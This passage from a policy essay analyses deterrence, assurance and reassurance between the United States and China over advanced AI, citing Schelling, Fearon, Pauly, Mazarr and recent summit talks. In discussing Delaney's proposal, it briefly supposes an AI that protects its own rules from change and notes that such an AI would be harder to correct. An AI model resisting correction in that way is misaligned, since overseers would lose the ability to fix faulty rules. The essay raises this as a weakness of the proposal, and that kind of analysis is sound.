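The United States and China meet these conditions only partly. Chinese leaders can read American opinion polls, but Americans know much less about what would happen to a Chinese leader who backed down over AI. The model also assumes that the two sides can divide what they are disputing. They could bargain over inspections or the number of chips each may use, but a promise to sabotage any intelligence recursion leaves little room for compromise. If one side kept that promise and the other kept a pledge to retaliate, a recursion would lead to an attack and then a counterattack. This is a more specific version of Fearon's finding that leaders who can tie their hands run a greater risk of war.

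### False alarms

A government that binds itself can regret it if a mistake triggers its response, even if no rival has made a pledge. Patell and Guest discuss this problem for penalties that take effect automatically. If officials can override the penalty, a powerful state may find a way to escape it, but if nobody can, a false alarm could be disastrous. They add that an enemy might forge evidence to trigger the response. In a standoff over AI, a third country could do the same to make two rivals fight.

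Small error rates add up. Suppose a government has bound itself to sabotage any intelligence recursion, and its monitoring has a 1 per cent chance each month of falsely reporting one. The chance of at least one false alarm in five years is about 45 per cent. If both countries had such a system, the chance of at least one mistaken attack in that time would be about 70 per cent.

If officials review each alarm and catch nine out of ten false ones, the five-year risk for one country falls to about 6 per cent. They may also dismiss some real violations, but the threat can still deter despite some of these mistakes. In the original sabotage example, the racing state stopped if the chance of sabotage was above two thirds, so officials could wrongly dismiss almost a third of real violations without losing the deterrent. In the spring of 2026, American officials had time to look again at the evidence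 about the Chinese ship and call off the boarding, which would have gone ahead under a fixed response.

### Why a threat needs a promise

False alarms also weaken a threat because the target may expect to suffer even if it complies. An assurance is a believable promise that the threatened harm will not come if the target complies. Schelling wrote that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if it carries the implied promise "And if you stop I won't".

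Suppose the racing state faces an 80 per cent chance of sabotage if it races. It gains 10 if it races unopposed and loses 5 if it is sabotaged, so it would lose 2 on average by racing and would stop if stopping made it safe. But if it still faced a 40 per cent chance of sabotage after stopping, and would again lose 5 if sabotaged, it would also lose 2 on average by stopping. The threat would then give it no reason to stop.

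Schelling thought assurance was easier to give with deterrence than with compellence. A state that deters is already holding back, so its rival can see what compliance would bring. With compellence, a state that demands a retreat of one mile has to convince its rival that it won't then demand a second. A state that begins with small acts of sabotage, as in MAIM's escalation ladder, is no longer holding back, so it gives up much of deterrence's advantage.

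Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that power makes the problem worse, because a stronger state can more easily carry out its threats but can also more easily attack a rival that has complied. They cite an earlier review of 15 prominent American attempts at coercion that found no complete success, although few of the targets can have doubted American power. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for instance, the United States would not promise that Saddam Hussein could stay in power if he gave up forbidden weapons, so he had little to gain by cooperating.

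Libya is a more awkward case for anyone who wants to reassure a rival. Muammar Gaddafi repeatedly asked for promises that the United States would not try to overthrow him, and received them before dismantling his nuclear programme in 2003. In 2011 the United States joined a military intervention against his government. The assurance helped produce an agreement, but the intervention probably made later assurances harder to believe.

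Cebul and colleagues tested their argument in a survey experiment with a nationally representative sample of Americans, who read about an imaginary dispute in which China made demands of the United States. Respondents were more willing to accept the demands when both the threats and the assurances were credible. When the scenario made China more powerful, they found its threats more believable and its assurances less so. They found its assurances more believable when China had shown restraint after earlier concessions. The respondents were members of the public, not heads of government, but the results fit the historical cases.

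Reid Pauly, who also co-wrote the study of nuclear brinkmanship, calls the tension between threats and promises the "assurance dilemma". He set out the theory in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024), using the bargaining over Iran's nuclear programme as his case, and developed it in *The Art of Coercion* (2025). He reports that American threats have succeeded between 18 and 31 per cent of the time, depending on how one counts. Poor assurance is only one possible reason for the failures, because governments often threaten targets that already have strong reasons to refuse. But Pauly also found that American national security strategy documents contain thirteen times as many threats as assurances, so the United States has at least neglected assurance.

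### What a state that stops would have to believe

Pauly gives three reasons why a target may fear punishment even after it complies, and all of them apply to AI. The first is that the threatener may have other demands. China and the United States also quarrel over Taiwan, trade and chip exports, so a state that stopped its AI project might suffer the same cyberattacks over something else. Pauly advises threateners to separate their demands, so that a target that meets one is spared a particular punishment. For AI, this would mean reserving some forms of sabotage for AI disputes only, which intelligence agencies would probably resist.

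Another threatener may also attack. Even if China kept its word, Russia might go on sabotaging an American project, and the Americans might not know which country was responsible. To solve this, Pauly proposes that the threatener show that it controls anyone else who could impose the punishment. The United States has some influence over its allies, but China can't make promises on Russia's behalf.

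Finally, the target may reveal something by complying. A state that declared and halted a secret project would tell its rival where the data centres were and how far the research had got, and the rival could use this to plan an attack or make further demands. Pauly suggests that the threatener first tell the target what the threatener already knows, so that the target gives away less by admitting it. But a government that revealed what it knew about an AI project might also reveal how it had found out.

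The state that stops also has to believe that its rival has stopped. In the sabotage example, a state loses 6 if its rival races and nobody interferes. If the racing state saw a one-in-three chance that its rival was secretly continuing, it would lose 2 on average by stopping, the same as by racing with an 80 per cent chance of sabotage. Smaller risks could together produce the same average loss, for example a 20 per cent chance of sabotage after stopping and a one-in-six chance that its rival was cheating.

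The rival need not remove all doubt that it will hold back if the target concedes. Pauly notes that a target that concedes is always betting that the punishment will not come, and that it will accept a higher risk of being harmed anyway if the threatened punishment is more severe. But a state that threatens sabotage without offering inspections of its own projects is asking its target to accept a rather large risk.

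### Promising not to use a lead

Some writers would rather bind states to restraint than to sabotage. In *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, the Toda Peace Institute, a peace research organisation, distinguishes two kinds of promise. "Coercive assurance" accompanies a threat and depends on the target's compliance. General reassurance means persuading a rival that one is not dangerous.

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could offer general reassurance about AI. They imagine that it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could get what it wants from any rival and keep that position indefinitely. Before then, it would try to convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it could, so that they have less reason to attack its AI projects.

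One difficulty is that a penalty that looks enormous today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made much richer. Governments also change, so even if China believed the current president, it could not know who would hold office when the United States became dominant, or how the prospect of so much power would affect that person.

Patell and Guest adapt Fearon's signalling model to show that a government can't reassure its rivals through sunk costs. Suppose the American government would lose 20 from a preventive war. A restrained government, with nothing to gain from dominating its rivals, would spend up to 20 on reassurance to avoid the war. An aggressive government that valued domination at 50 would spend up to 70, because it would avoid the war and dominate its rivals later. It would therefore match whatever the restrained government spent. When governments use sunk costs to make threats,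 one that means what it says has more reason to spend than one that is bluffing, but with reassurance the lying government has more reason to spend.

Tying hands can still work, but the penalty for breaking the promise must be at least as large as the gain from breaking it, which is 50 in this example. Both kinds of government would then make the promise and keep it, so the rival would not learn which kind it faced but would not need to know.

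Ordinary audience costs would probably fall far short of this, so Patell and Guest look for bigger penalties. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, on the understanding that it would lose them if it attacked anyone. A dominant United States might take the chips back by force, though it would have to do so while also attacking its rival. The chips might also lose much of their value once AI made computing abundant. Patell and Guest speculatively suggest that the United States could instead hand over prized historical artefacts, because AI can't make more of them.

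Another proposal is to require American AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. Delaney has a similar idea, in which the AI would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block attempts to build a successor without the same rule. He finds it hard to imagine any other promise that would bind the United States after it became dominant, since other countries could no longer put pressure on it. But developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and rivals would struggle to check that no secret system lacked the rule. An AI that protected its own rules from change would also be harder to correct if those rules turned out to be bad.

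Congress could provide a more familiar kind of restraint by taking a larger role in decisions to use force, but the law would need careful drafting. A bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. It might not have covered a first strike with AI-designed weapons, which could take an afternoon and involve no soldiers.

Patell and Guest concede that reassurance would be very difficult if a rival were certain that the United States would become dominant and would use its power. They are more hopeful about a rival that is unsure whether such dominance is possible, whether the United States will achieve it, or whether the United States would abuse it. A modest promise might then be enough to keep the rival from attacking, and it would not have to last forever if the rival expected to catch up.

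This is plausible for fears of domination, but a promise of restraint does not reduce the danger that the Americans will lose control of their AI. In the middle stage of the earlier example, the chance of dominance or disaster was 0.4, and an unbound government attacked if that chance was above 0.24. Suppose half of the 0.4 came from each danger. The promise would leave the 0.2 from loss of control unchanged, so to prevent an attack it would have to cut the 0.2 from domination to below 0.04, a reduction of more than four fifths. If the whole 0.4 came from domination, a reduction of just over two fifths would be enough.

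If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect the loser of the race, a promise of restraint would be less necessary, and it would be easier to believe because the loser could still punish a breach.

### Promising not to attack

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, a proposal he describes as a mirror image of MAIM. He accepts that they trust each other too little for promises to solve the problem. His strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, also includes close intelligence on the other side's AI, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and above all protection against attacks and accidents. The aim is to leave each side able to retaliate, so that neither expects to get away with a first strike.

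The promise and the protection could together prevent sabotage even if neither was enough alone. In the middle stage, suppose better protection cut the chance that sabotage would succeed from 0.5 to 0.35. Sabotage would then avert an average loss of 14, which is still more than its expected cost of 12. A penalty of 3 for breaking the promise would also be too small by itself, because it would raise the expected cost only to 15, while sabotage would avert an average loss of 20. With both, the loss averted would be 14 and the cost 15, so the government would not attack.

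A defender of MAIM could reply that this promise gives a reckless state permission to continue. Mazarr wants both countries to keep investing, and his promise doesn't limit what they may build. If one of them came close to losing control of a superintelligence, the other would have promised not to interfere and would find it harder to step in. Mazarr's answer depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, as he expects, which would give governments time to deal with each danger as it appears. He acknowledges that a single dramatic threshold could change how leaders see the race. Collecting more intelligence might also undermine the promise, since a list of a rival's most important AI facilities could also serve as a list of targets.

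Frelinger and Mueller's "rideout" strategy relies less on the rival's goodwill. It is inspired by the measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter the new weapons that a rival might build with AI. It would prioritize avoiding disaster and keeping as many options as possible for later, and would not try to win the race or slow it down.

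An advantage of riding out the transition is that the United States could begin without China's agreement and without knowing how close China was to superintelligence. As with protection in general, much of the spending comes first, and private companies may resist security measures that slow them down. China might also see American preparations to defeat its new weapons as preparations for an attack. Since the strategy does not restrict AI development, it offers no direct way to stop a project that is getting out of control.

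### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

A channel like this could reduce the risk of a mistaken response. If malware spread further than its makers intended, or forces headed for the wrong ship because of a faulty AI report, officials could explain before the other side acted. This works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China declined the American defence secretary's request for a call. The other side must also believe the explanation, and a government that had carried out secret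 sabotage would have good reason to use the channel to deny it.

President Trump and President Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). The agreement Bessent described would go further than the one Xi and President Biden reached in Lima in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

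If both governments meant what Bessent described, they have ruled out automatic military responses, though covert sabotage by an intelligence agency might not count as a military decision. But these public accounts contain no promise to leave the other side's AI projects alone, no limit on those projects, and no red line. Either government could also later deny accepting Bessent's version.

Leaders sometimes keep unwritten promises. In 1962 the Kennedy administration refused to put in writing its promise to remove American missiles from Turkey, but it had removed them by April 1963. But Khrushchev could find out whether the missiles were gone. It would be much harder for China or the United States to check that a human was making the other's military decisions.
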